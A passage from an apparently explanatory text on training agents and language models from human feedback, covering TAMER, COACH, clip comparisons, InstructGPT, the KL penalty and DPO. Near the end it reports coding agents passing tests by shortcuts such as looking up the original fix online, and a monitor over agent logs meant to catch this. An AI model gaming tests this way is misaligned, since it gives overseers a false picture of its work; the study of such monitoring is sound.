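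With live scoring, the agent therefore improved quickly at first but levelled off at a low standard of play. Most testers stopped by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could train the agent to play any better. They may no longer have been able to see which placements were reducing the number of lines the agent cleared. The reward model may also have been too simple, since it was only a weighted sum of board features.

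The simple reward model worked poorly when the input was a screen image. In *Deep TAMER* (2017), the original method failed to learn the Atari game Bowling from pixels, but a version with a deep neural network as its reward model succeeded. After 7 minutes of training it scored higher than the people training it, and after 15 minutes it passed an expert player. People can thus train an agent to play better than they do, as long as they can recognise good play.

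### What people use the reward for

All of this assumes that a press is a judgement of what the agent has just done. For *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) built a computer game, Sophie's Kitchen, in which a person taught a simulated robot by moving a coloured bar that set its reward. The robot was an ordinary reinforcement learner, so it learned to maximise the total reward it received over time.

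*Reinforcement learning with human teachers* reports that people used rewards to guide what the robot would do next, as well as to judge what it had done. They also praised more than they punished. MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen* reports that the bias towards praise held when the researchers added up the feedback across all situations, and that people changed their strategy as they formed an idea of how the robot learned.

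Both habits can mislead training. Suppose the robot turns towards a bowl and the person gives a reward to encourage it to pick the bowl up. The program applies the reward to the turn, because it can only reward what has already happened. TAMER has this problem too.

Too much praise causes trouble when a program adds up rewards. For example, if a person gives a robot +1 for each step towards the oven and −0.5 for each step away, the robot gains 0.5 every time it steps forward and back, so it can earn more by pacing than by finishing the task. Researchers call this a positive reward cycle. TAMER avoids it by considering only the next score.

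The MIT researchers found that an agent designed around these habits learned faster. They recommend that the agent show what it is about to do, for example by looking at an object, so that people can time their feedback better. A separate "try this next" button would also keep guidance out of the scores.

### Scores that depend on earlier behaviour

Knox and Stone suspected that testers raise their standards as an agent improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this with a virtual dog in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They asked people recruited online to train the dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones, and told them the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. After every step, participants moved a slider between −50 (punishment) and +50 (praise).

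The dog's behaviour was in fact scripted. In the first two rounds it walked straight through the green squares, took a safe detour or took the best route, depending on the group. In the third round every dog took the detour. The researchers compared the scores for that round's first step, which was identical for everyone.

| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Median score for the same step | Mean score |
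|---|---|---|
| Bad: crossed the green squares | +24 | +9.8 |
| Alright: took the detour | −23.5 | −18.3 |
| Good: took the best route | −18 | −10.8 |

People praised the step when it improved on the dog's earlier behaviour and punished it otherwise. The "bad" group differed significantly from the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. Scores also varied widely within each group, so the dog's earlier behaviour explains only part of the disagreement. Pooling the three groups as training data would show mild disapproval of the step on average, with no way to separate the effect of the dog's earlier behaviour from other sources of disagreement.

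MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such scores resemble a quantity called the *advantage*:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is the total reward to expect after taking action *a*, and V is the total to expect from the agent's current behaviour. Suppose three actions have Q values of 2, 5 and 9. If the agent nearly always takes the worst one, V is about 2 and the middle action has an advantage (Q − V) of +3. Once the agent has learned to take the best action, V is about 9 and the middle action has an advantage of −4. If the agent always takes the middle action, that action's advantage is zero, which would explain why people stop praising behaviour that has become routine.

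Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the score to change the policy directly, without a reward model:

change in weights = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here *f* is the tester's score, α sets the size of the step, and π(s, a) is the probability that the policy takes the action. The gradient ∇π shows how each weight affects that probability. A positive score makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Frequent actions collect more scores, and dividing by π corrects for that. If the scores follow the advantage, the updates lead to a policy that no small change can improve.

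### How COACH and TAMER treat weak praise

MacGlashan and colleagues tried both algorithms on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds from a camera image. The tester used a game controller to give scores of −1, +1 or +4. COACH assigned each score to the action taken six steps (about 0.2 seconds) earlier and gave gradually less weight to the actions before it. The weight halved about every half second for a score of +1 or −1, but took nearly four minutes to halve for +4, so a single +4 could reinforce everything the robot had done in the session.

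COACH learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simple ones, such as following a ball, but failed on the two that the tester built up from parts. In one, the robot had to move back and forth between a ball and a cylinder, but it forgot some of what it had learned about the ball while learning about the cylinder. In the other, the tester used the ball to lure the robot to the cylinder and then rewarded the whole approach, but TAMER cannot reinforce a long series of past actions.

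The researchers traced the forgetting to the way TAMER interprets a score. They rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near the ball, then trained it to move forward when it saw the cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded this once, it moved forward.

Suppose that after the rapid presses TAMER predicts a score of 6 for staying and 3 for moving. If the tester then gives a single +1 to mean "good", TAMER lowers its prediction for staying, because 1 is less than 6. If that prediction falls below 3, the robot moves. In COACH, by contrast, any positive score makes the action more likely.

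This demonstration was not an even comparison, because one of the researchers did the training and used strategies that suit COACH. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* later showed that COACH can also learn suboptimal behaviour, whether testers' scores express the immediate reward, the action's correctness or its advantage. It proposed a variant that provably works for all three.

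*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to learn from raw pixels in Minecraft. But COACH still learns only while someone is giving feedback, and a program learning an Atari game by reinforcement may need thousands of hours of play.

### Comparing short clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, separated the tester's work from the agent's practice. Their system ran three processes at the same time:

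1. The policy acted in the game or simulation. The reward model gave each moment a predicted reward, and reinforcement learning adjusted the policy to increase the total.
2. Software cut pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the recent behaviour. A person chose the better clip, called it a tie or answered "can't tell".
3. The reward model trained on the answers, and the updated model supplied the rewards for the next stretch of practice.

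The testers watched less than 1% of what the agent did as it practised. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison. For 5,000 comparisons, the longer version of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) estimates costs of about $36 for labour at the US minimum wage and about $25 for computing.

That version also includes the contractors' instructions. Before judging an Atari game, they had to play it for five minutes. They then had to choose the clip "in which better things happen", considering only what they saw and giving no credit for how the agent had got there or for a stronger starting position. For the robots, the instructions ranked the criteria. Hopper, for example, was to be judged first on moving to the right, with its height used only to break ties.

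The researchers also had to stop the task from revealing the goal. They covered the score on the Atari screen and hid the ends of games from the agent. If a simulation stops whenever the robot falls over, the agent can learn something about falling even without a reward.

### How a choice becomes a loss

The reward model gives a value to each moment, but the tester judges a whole clip. Christiano and colleagues therefore added up the predicted rewards over each clip and applied the Bradley-Terry formula to the two totals. If the totals are 1.2 for the first clip and 0.4 for the second, then

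P = e^1.2 / (e^1.2 + e^0.4) = 3.32 / (3.32 + 1.49) = 0.69

The model predicts a 69% chance that the tester will choose the first clip. If the tester does, the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37. If the tester chooses the second clip, the loss is −ln 0.31 = 1.17, and training changes the weights more, to bring the two totals closer together or reverse their order. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, which gives a loss of 0.77 here. "Can't tell" answers are left out of the data.

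As in Tesauro's paired training, only the difference between the two totals matters. The label doesn't identify which moment made a clip better, so a single comparison raises the value of every moment in the preferred clip. Moments that were there by chance also appear in rejected clips, and over thousands of comparisons the increases and decreases in their values cancel out.

The formula has trouble with careless answers. If the totals differ by 8, the model predicts the choice with 99.97% confidence, and one slip of the finger produces a loss of 8. Training would then distort the model to accommodate the slip. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random. Half of those would be wrong by chance, so the prediction becomes

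P′ = 0.9 × P + 0.05

In the example, 69% becomes 67%, and the losses barely change, to 0.40 and 1.11. But P′ can never fall below 5%, so no single answer can produce a loss above −ln 0.05, or about 3.

### Results on robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues measured success with the true reward, which they withheld from the agent. They also ran the system with a simulated tester, a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. This let them separate the limits of the method from human mistakes.

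| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Clear learning on most, better than training on the true reward in Enduro, failure to pass the first level of Qbert |
| Hopper robot doing backflips | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Half-Cheetah robot moving on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour |
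| Staying level with other cars in Enduro | About 1,300 | Stayed level for much of the time, but changes of background confused it |

Such a method is meant for behaviours like the last three. Nobody had a formula for a good backflip, but the researchers could recognise one, and they trained the agent to do it with less than an hour of their own feedback. But they had no true reward to check the result against, so the evidence of success is the videos.

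On the robot tasks, comparisons from people ranged from half as useful as those from the simulated tester to equally useful. But the results with people come from one run per task, while the other curves are averages of several, so small differences mean little.

People sometimes did better than the simulated tester. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that acts at random rarely overtakes a car, so the true reward gave it little to learn from. Human testers preferred clips that showed any progress towards overtaking, and the agent learned from those preferences. Telling testers to prefer clips in which a four-legged robot called Ant stood upright had a similar effect.

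### Choosing which clips to show

When testers can give only a few thousand answers about millions of moments, it seems sensible to ask about the clips that would improve the model most. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the answers. They drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, had all three models predict which clip the tester would choose in each pair, and showed the tester the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

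They then compared choosing pairs by disagreement with choosing them at random, and random choice worked better on some tasks. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, also found that selecting by disagreement was no improvement and slowed the updates, so they chose clips at random. Three models give only a crude estimate of uncertainty, and the pairs on which they disagree may be strange ones that are of little use for learning about ordinary behaviour. A project starting today would do well to start with random pairs and adopt a more complex rule only if it works better in a trial.

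The length of the clips mattered more. Christiano and colleagues found that on the robot tasks, they would have needed many more answers to get the same results if testers had compared single frames instead of clips. The model learned more per answer from longer clips, but less per frame. Testers spent most of their time on very short clips working out the situation, so shortening a clip below a second or two saved almost no time. Beyond that point, judging time grew in proportion to length, and the researchers chose the shortest clips in that range. The best length depends on the task, and they suspected that their Qbert clips were too short for people to follow.

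In another test, the researchers replaced comparisons with exact scores from the simulated tester. On the robot tasks, training on comparisons worked much better, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that the model had trouble matching them. On Atari, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither comparisons nor scores worked consistently better.

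### Gathering all the labels before training

When Christiano and colleagues collected every comparison at the start and none during training, some agents in the table-tennis game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. They played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence.

At the start an agent plays almost at random, so the early clips contain only clumsy play. A reward model can learn from them that missing the ball is bad, but they contain few examples of winning. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that no tester has judged, where the reward model's predictions are unreliable. Reinforcement learning then pushes the policy towards behaviour whose reward the model overestimates.

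Ibarz and colleagues showed that even a well-trained reward model has this weakness. They froze the reward models from successful runs and used each one to train a new agent from scratch. In three of the nine games (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye), the new agent did much worse than the original. It found behaviour that the model overvalued, so the predicted reward rose steeply while the game score collapsed. In the original runs, testers had seen such behaviour as soon as it became common and marked it down.

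A practical solution is to keep collecting comparisons throughout training. Both teams asked for 500 comparisons at the start of an Atari run, then gradually asked less often. A sudden rise in predicted reward is a good reason to look at new clips right away, since a real task has no hidden game score to reveal the problem. New comparisons help only if the testers can see what is wrong, and they could not when a robot hand only appeared to grasp an object.

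### Adding demonstrations

Comparing clips of an agent's behaviour can't teach it about something it never does. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to make a long series of precise moves before scoring. An agent that moves at random never scores, so nearly every pair of clips is a tie. Ibarz and colleagues found that 6,800 comparisons alone produced no progress in this game or in Private Eye.

To address this, the researchers had an expert play first. The policy learned to imitate the recorded games before the cycle of clips and comparisons began. The demonstrations for Montezuma's Revenge amounted to about 20 minutes of play, whereas 6,800 comparisons take about nine hours at the researchers' assumed rate of 750 an hour. Across the games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level. Even a fifth of the demonstrations, often a single episode of play, made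 a significant difference in the games that needed them.

The comparisons also helped, and about 1,000 of them were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. In Pong, the expert lost by eight points on average, while the trained agent won by about 19. The agent could not have learned to play that well by imitation alone, because the expert's games contained no examples of it.

The researchers also used the demonstrations to generate labels automatically. They paired clips of the expert with clips of the agent from the start of the run, when it had only learned to imitate the expert, and recorded the expert's as better. This helped in the three games where exploration is hardest but hurt in Breakout. The expert there had not used the best strategy, tunnelling behind the wall of bricks, so the labels favoured mediocre play.

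Most of these results used a simulated tester. When people compared the clips instead, performance was similar in most games but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. People mislabelled 5–10% of pairs of clips, which mattered little except in Montezuma's Revenge. They also tried to steer the agent. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, which the game's score doesn't penalise, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they favoured hitting the ball over scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop because the restart gave it an easy hit.

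Thomaz and Breazeal saw the same habit in the kitchen, where people rewarded the robot for what they hoped it would do next. Yet similar steering had helped in Enduro and with the Ant robot. The difference seems to be whether the agent can keep earning the intermediate reward without getting closer to the goal. A car that keeps making progress towards overtaking will eventually overtake, but a paddle can hit easy balls forever without winning. Before telling testers to reward an intermediate step, it helps to consider how an agent would behave if that step were its only source of reward.

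### When to ask for a score and when for a comparison

Live scores work well when an agent can learn the task in minutes, one tester stays for the whole session, and the actions are slow enough to judge individually. The tester sees the effect of each score and can correct a misunderstanding immediately. Comparisons work better when training lasts longer than a person can watch, or when several people contribute to the same data.

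The dog study suggests why scores are hard to combine. Participants scored the dog partly against its earlier behaviour, but the data recorded only their scores, not the earlier behaviour. When testers compare two clips, the record includes both behaviours, and a tester whose standards have risen can still prefer the same clip. Christiano and colleagues report that people were more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them, but they publish no figures, and their test of scores against comparisons used a simulated tester whose answers were always consistent. The advantage of comparisons is therefore plausible but not well measured.

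Scores are necessary when the size of a difference matters. Ibarz and colleagues point out that the result of a comparison is the same whether a clip worth 10 loses to one worth 11 or to one worth 100. In the submarine game Seaquest, the comparisons did not show how much more valuable it was to bring divers to the surface than to keep shooting, and the agent never learned to surface. A project also needs some scores, or at least a pass mark, to decide whether the better of two behaviours is good enough to use.

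Anyone who collects scores over weeks can check whether testers' standards have changed by occasionally repeating old clips among the new ones. If the scores for the repeated clips fall, the testers have become stricter, and a lower average score for new behaviour may not mean that the agent has got worse.

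## Fine-tuning language models on testers' choices

The method that trained simulated robots to do backflips also works on text. Testers compare written answers instead of video clips, and the policy is a language model whose actions are words. Unlike the robots, a language model is already skilled when the testers first see it, because it has learned to predict the next word in a large amount of text. Training has to change its answers without ruining that skill.

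In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out the version of this method that became standard. They applied it to GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and called the result InstructGPT. Two earlier OpenAI projects had worked out most of the steps. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried the method on short pieces of text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, and Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) improved it on summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*.

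### From instructions to a reward model

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as testers for InstructGPT, after a screening test that included spotting sensitive content. Their instructions had to specify which quality to put first when two conflicted, as when a user asked for something harmful. The contractors put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, so the reward model learned that priority. In the final evaluation, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because the researchers cared most about those. Ouyang and colleagues deliberately used different priorities for training and evaluation to postpone some difficult design decisions.

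The instructions given to contractors can also lead a model to develop unwanted habits. InstructGPT hedged on easy questions, and the researchers suspect this is partly because they told the contractors to reward answers that admit uncertainty. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, the model answered that there was no way to predict this accurately.

Written rules leave many cases open, so Ziegler and colleagues also gave their testers 50 to 100 comparisons that the researchers had labelled. Stiennon and colleagues answered testers' questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback.

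The next step, supervised fine-tuning, is to train the model to reproduce good example answers. For InstructGPT, contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts. Many of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions, with at most 200 from any one customer. The first version had no such customers, so the contractors made up prompts for it.

The model's loss on held-out example answers started to rise after one pass through the data, but the team trained it for 16 passes because human ratings kept improving. This loss is a poor guide to when to stop training, because a model can get worse at predicting one contractor's exact words while getting better at answering the question.

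The fine-tuned model then writes several answers to each prompt, and a tester ranks them. Testers have to read the prompt anyway, so showing more answers at once reduces the work per judgement. Ziegler's testers picked the best of four answers, while InstructGPT's ranked between four and nine, which gives 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt.

Ziegler and colleagues had first asked for scores from 1 to 10. Two good testers would often use the scale differently, and if most scores were 7 or 8, a careless tester could pass the quality checks by always entering one of those. The scores also drifted during training as testers adjusted to the changing model's output. Testers' standards thus shifted in a working project, as the virtual-dog experiment had suggested they might.

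To make a reward model, Ouyang and colleagues copied the fine-tuned language model and replaced its last layer, which chooses the next word, with one that outputs a single number. They trained this model on pairs of answers with the Bradley-Terry formula, as was done with the reward model for clips. But the 36 comparisons in one ranking are far from independent, because they reuse the same answers. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, each answer could appear in as many as eight separate updates, and the reward model overfitted (learned the particular examples instead of the general pattern) in one pass. Putting all the comparisons from a prompt into the same update solved the problem.

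Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so the researchers finally shifted the scale to make the contractors' own example answers average zero. They used a reward model with 6 billion weights even for the policy with 175 billion, because training a reward model of the larger size could be unstable.

### The penalty for moving away from the starting model

The last step, reinforcement learning against the reward model, needs no new labels. For this step, InstructGPT's training used 31,000 customer prompts without human judgements. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy.

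Many small updates can still add up to a large change in a model. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to continue stories in a positive tone, with an automatic classifier supplying the reward and nothing keeping the model close to its original behavior. It wrote strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". This text was so unlike the classifier's training data that the reward was no guide to its quality.

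The remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward:

penalised reward = r − b × ln(new probability / old probability)

Here *r* is the reward model's score for an answer, and *b* (papers usually write β) sets the strength of the penalty. The old probability is the starting model's chance of writing that answer, and the new probability is the policy's. The resulting reward is lower than *r* if the policy is more likely than the starting model to write the answer, and higher than *r* if it is less likely.

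Training has nothing more to gain once every answer earns the same penalised reward, because moving probability from one answer to another no longer raises the average. Setting the penalised rewards equal and solving for the new probability gives

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r / b)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so the results still have to be scaled to add up to 100%. Suppose a model has only two answers to the ticket question. It gives the flawed one 80% of the time and the sound one 20% of the time, and the reward model scores the flawed answer −1 and the sound answer +1.

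| Answer | Old probability | Reward | exp(r/b) at b = 1 | Product | New probability at b = 1 | New probability at b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 80% | −1 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 35% | 7% |
| Sound | 20% | +1 | 2.72 | 0.54 | 65% | 93% |

The products at *b* = 1 add up to 0.84, and dividing each by this total gives new probabilities of 0.65 for the sound answer and 0.35 for the flawed one. At these probabilities, the sound answer's penalised reward is 1 − ln(0.65/0.20) = −0.18, and the flawed answer's is −1 − ln(0.35/0.80) = −0.18. Training stops there because the two are equal. Halving *b* lets the same rewards move the policy much further.

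Because the formula multiplies the old probability, an answer the starting model almost never gives will tend to stay unlikely. If the sound answer had begun at 0.1%, the same rewards would raise it only to 0.7% at b = 1 and to 5% at b = 0.5. This is one reason to collect example answers first, as Ibarz and colleagues had to do in Montezuma's Revenge.

The formula describes the policy that training approaches, but a real run may stop short of it. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best possible policy for their automatic reward, and their model was still well short of it after two million practice texts. They also found that runs with the same *b* could end up at quite different distances from the starting model, so in some experiments they set a target distance instead and let the program adjust *b*. The program raised *b* by up to 2% per update when the policy had moved too far and lowered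 it when the policy had not moved far enough.

Even with the penalty, reinforcement learning left InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Strengthening the penalty by raising *b* greatly reduced the reward and never fully restored scores on the two reading tests that the team used for tuning. Mixing in some of the original next-word training worked better and had little effect on how much testers liked the answers, but some of the losses remained.

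### Direct preference optimisation

A full RLHF run keeps several large models in memory and generates new text throughout training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the policy can learn from the comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

Their derivation runs the penalty formula backwards. If Z is the total that scales the probabilities to 100% (0.84 in the example), then

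new = old × exp(r / b) / Z, and so r = b × ln(new / old) + b × ln Z

Any policy therefore implies a reward for each answer, which can be read off from how much more or less likely the answer has become. Z is hard to compute, because it is a sum over every answer the model could give. But Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards, and both answers belong to the same prompt and have the same Z, so it cancels:

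r(preferred) − r(rejected) = b × ln(new / old) for the preferred answer − b × ln(new / old) for the rejected answer

If this difference is *d*, the predicted probability of the tester's choice is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ). The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, as it would be for a reward model. Training adjusts the policy's own weights to reduce this loss.

In the ticket example, the policy starts identical to the old model, so *d* is 0, the predicted probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. When the policy gives the sound answer a probability of 65% and the flawed one 35%, with b = 1, *d* is 1.18 + 0.82 = 2 and the predicted probability is 88%. A reward model with scores of +1 and −1 also predicts 88%. So if testers choose the sound answer in 88% of comparisons, both methods have the same target.

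If every recorded choice favours the sound answer, no finite difference in reward fits the data perfectly, and the loss keeps falling as the flawed answer's probability approaches zero. The penalty then restrains the policy less than one would expect from the value of *b*, and how far the policy moves also depends on the number of passes through the data.

Direct preference optimization gives an update more weight when the policy's implied rewards rank the rejected answer above the preferred one. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists simpler implementation and more stable training as the method's main benefits.

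Rafailov and colleagues tested direct preference optimisation on the summary comparisons that Stiennon's team had collected. With OpenAI's GPT-4 as judge, its summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. When people compared summaries from the two methods, they chose direct preference optimisation 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose it 54% of the time when the question mentioned conciseness, but only 47% of the time when asked just which summary was better. The wording of the question changed which method won, which is a reason to check any AI judge against human judgments before relying on it.

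The largest model in these experiments had about 6 billion weights, so the results don't show which method is better for today's much larger models. The basic form of direct preference optimisation also uses a fixed set of answers, so a language model trained this way needs fresh comparisons of its own answers, as the Pong agents did.

### From story endings to InstructGPT

The three OpenAI projects gradually widened the task and changed how testers worked.

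| | Ziegler and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Continue stories in a given style; summarise | Summarise Reddit posts | Follow almost any written instruction |
| Weights in the policy | 774 million | 1.3 and 6.7 billion | 1.3, 6 and 175 billion |
| What the tester did | Picked the best of four | Picked the better of two | Ranked four to nine |
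| Amount of data | 5,000 choices per style; 60,000 for each kind of summary | 64,832 comparisons | Rankings for 33,000 prompts |

Style was easy to train. Once the model had been trained on 5,000 choices, testers preferred its "positive and happy" continuations to the starting model's 88% of the time, and its "vividly descriptive" ones 86% of the time. Training on 20,000 choices brought no clear improvement.

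The summarization model mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Testers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles, but they liked it slightly less than a program that always copied the first three sentences.

Part of the reason for this is that Ziegler and colleagues told testers to mark down information that wasn't in the text, but didn't mention copying. A copied sentence is usually true, and the researchers judged 26 of 30 copied Reddit summaries accurate, compared with 6 of 30 from the starting model. They also suspected that some testers checked mainly for copying, because it is a quick way to confirm a summary's accuracy. The labels arrived continuously during training, and the team did not catch the habit in time.

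In the same project, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward overnight. This would normally have also rewarded the policy for moving away from ordinary language, producing gibberish. But the error also reversed the sign of the penalty, which cancelled that effect. The penalty still kept the policy close to natural English while training pushed the policy toward the text that testers would like least. In the ticket example at b = 1, reversing only the rewards would raise the flawed answer from 80% to 97%.

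The instructions told testers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. The reward model learned from their labels to give such text very low scores. Because the sign was reversed, training pushed the policy toward those low scores, and it soon wrote only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening. The testers had labeled the text correctly, and a more accurate reward model would have steered the policy more precisely toward what they rejected.

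The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after the run had finished. They suggested giving testers something like the cord in Toyota's factories that lets any worker stop the line. It would also help to run a quick check at the start, using the complete training code to score a few obviously good and obviously bad answers and confirming that the good ones score higher.

Stiennon and colleagues changed how they collected data because of this experience. They sent testers large batches and retrained the model between batches, which left time to check the labels. They trained the testers until their choices closely matched the researchers'. To limit the effect of length on the judgements, they kept only posts whose human-written summaries were between 24 and 48 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word).

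A model with 1.3 billion weights, trained on testers' choices, produced summaries that testers preferred to human-written ones 61% of the time. A model ten times larger that had only imitated human-written summaries was preferred 43% of the time. A 6.7-billion-weight model trained on testers' choices did better than both, partly because the models trained this way wrote longer summaries. After adjusting for length, testers still preferred the 6.7-billion-weight model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

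These results don't show that comparisons are the best use of testers' time. The comparisons took thousands of hours of paid work, while the human-written summaries were whatever Reddit users had attached to their own posts. The fairest rival method would have been to have testers spend as many hours writing excellent summaries for a model to imitate, but the team could not afford to do this.

InstructGPT showed that the procedure works on more than a single narrow task. Contractors preferred answers from its smallest version to those of GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many weights. They preferred the largest version over GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. On tasks where answers should use only a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement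 learning together used less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

Many of the judges had also produced the training data, so the model might have learned only their particular tastes. Contractors who had produced none of the data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. But they came from the same suppliers as the first group, so this is weak evidence about what the wider public would prefer.

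The model still failed on kinds of prompts that were rare in its training data. For example, when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave several possible reasons. The researchers thought that deliberately collecting such failures for training would make them much less common.

### Where the reward comes from in 2025 and 2026

RLHF is still the dominant way to train language models on human judgements, according to Coyne, although direct preference optimisation and related methods are becoming more common. Human choices are now one of several sources of reward. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes how the team trains coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands to complete a programming task. The team bases the agents' rewards on automatic tests, checklists, AI judges and users'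 replies.

Automatic tests have replaced the human tester for many programming tasks. The Qwen Team takes a bug that developers have fixed in a public project, along with the tests they wrote for it. The agent gets the project as it was before the fix and earns a reward if its repair passes the tests. A valid test must fail on the old version and pass on the developers' repaired one, but it may still check something the task description doesn't require. An AI judge screens the tasks for such mismatches, and the team found that tasks the agent never solved were much more likely to be faulty. Anyone who assumes that unsolved tasks are just the hardest ones may therefore be training on broken tests.

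Agents also found ways to pass without doing the work, such as looking up the original fix online. The team added a monitor that reads each agent's record of commands and web visits and lowers the reward for suspicious steps. They then compared training with and without the monitor on three public sets of programming tasks.

| Average over three sets of tasks | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
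| Passed the tests, no suspicious steps | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests, with suspicious steps | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests in all (sum of the rows above) | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The monitored agent passes fewer tests, so anyone choosing between the two agents by pass rate would have picked the one that cheated more. But the monitored agent trained against the same monitor that decides which passes count as clean, so some of its improvement could come from shortcuts the monitor doesn't detect. The team has a separate AI reviewer look for new shortcuts after each stretch of training, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

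Tests can't measure whether a web page looks good, so the Qwen Team uses *rubrics*, checklists of about 26 points per task on matters such as function, content and layout. An AI judge using these rubrics ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91, but it agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual pairs of pages. The treatment of ties may explain some of that gap. The gap still matters because a training reward grades one page at a time, so it is exposed to errors that averaging over hundreds of pages hides.

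The AI judges that looked only at code and fixed screenshots also rewarded length, and the model learned to write longer and longer code. The team therefore had a program open each page in a browser, click through it and record what happened, and the judge based its score on the recording as well as the code. The code then stayed about the same length. As a test, the team generated four pages for each task, used this judge to choose the best and trained the model to imitate that page. People no longer supplied the reward but still evaluated the result, and the model's score in the team's own human evaluation rose from 78 to 84.

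When the right answer depends on what people find acceptable, the reward still comes from human comparisons. Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyAlign*, collected such comparisons for AI assistants that can read a user's email and calendar and may reveal too much in a message. Their 599 participants compared 1,350 pairs of messages and provided 3,516 sets of judgements. Each person marked whether either message leaked something private or left out something relevant, chose the better one and explained why.

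Tamber and colleagues give people's choices and reasons to an AI judge instead of training a reward model on the choices alone. During training, the assistant writes several new messages for a situation that people have already assessed. The judge uses their choices and reasons to compare the new messages in pairs on a scale from −2 to +2. It sees each pair in both orders, in case it favours whichever comes first, and a message's reward is its average result against the others. The researchers report strong gains on their own privacy test and on existing ones. The method keeps the explanations that ordinary reward models discard, but it needs human notes for every training prompt, with more than two sets per prompt on average.

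Users' replies cost far less to collect. The Qwen Team gathered 125,528 sessions in which experienced software engineers at the company used a coding assistant for their daily work. An AI judge assessed what each reply suggested about the engineer's opinion of the previous answer. For example, "No, revert it" counts as a rejection, while asking for the next feature may imply approval. The judge had to cite the words it relied on, label doubtful cases neutral, and record separately whether a complaint was fair.

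After the opening requests, 76.6% of the replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Engineers mostly said nothing when the work was good, so these labels show what to avoid much more clearly than what to aim for. The volunteers who trained robots with a reward bar had the opposite bias, probably because they knew they were teaching, whereas the engineers were trying to finish their own work.

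The team trained the policy directly on the labelled sessions instead of training a reward model on these replies, because it expected the policy to exploit a reward model's errors. It reports a gain of 13.3 percentage points on one private benchmark. Software engineers can often tell whether code works by running it, so their complaints are better evidence than votes on a chatbot's conversation, such as those that contributed to GPT‑4o's flattery.

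Outsiders cannot fully repeat these experiments because the Qwen Team used unreleased versions of its models and, for several results, private benchmarks. More generally, Coyne finds that technical reports often give partial reasons, or none, for how developers choose testers, word instructions, check labels and combine conflicting judgements. Ouyang and colleagues had published the number of contractors, where most of them lived and how many prompts each stage used. No leading developer appears to publish what share of the reward for its newest model comes from people, or how many comparisons it bought. A developer that says it trained a model on human feedback could therefore mean anything from a million new comparisons to a few hundred used to calibrate an AI judge.

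## Marking where the mistake is

Comparisons and scores judge an answer as a whole, so they don't record which part of it was good or bad. Suppose a teacher buys five boxes of 12 pens, keeps 18 pens and shares the rest equally among six pupils, who already had two pens each. A language model works out how many pens each pupil now has:

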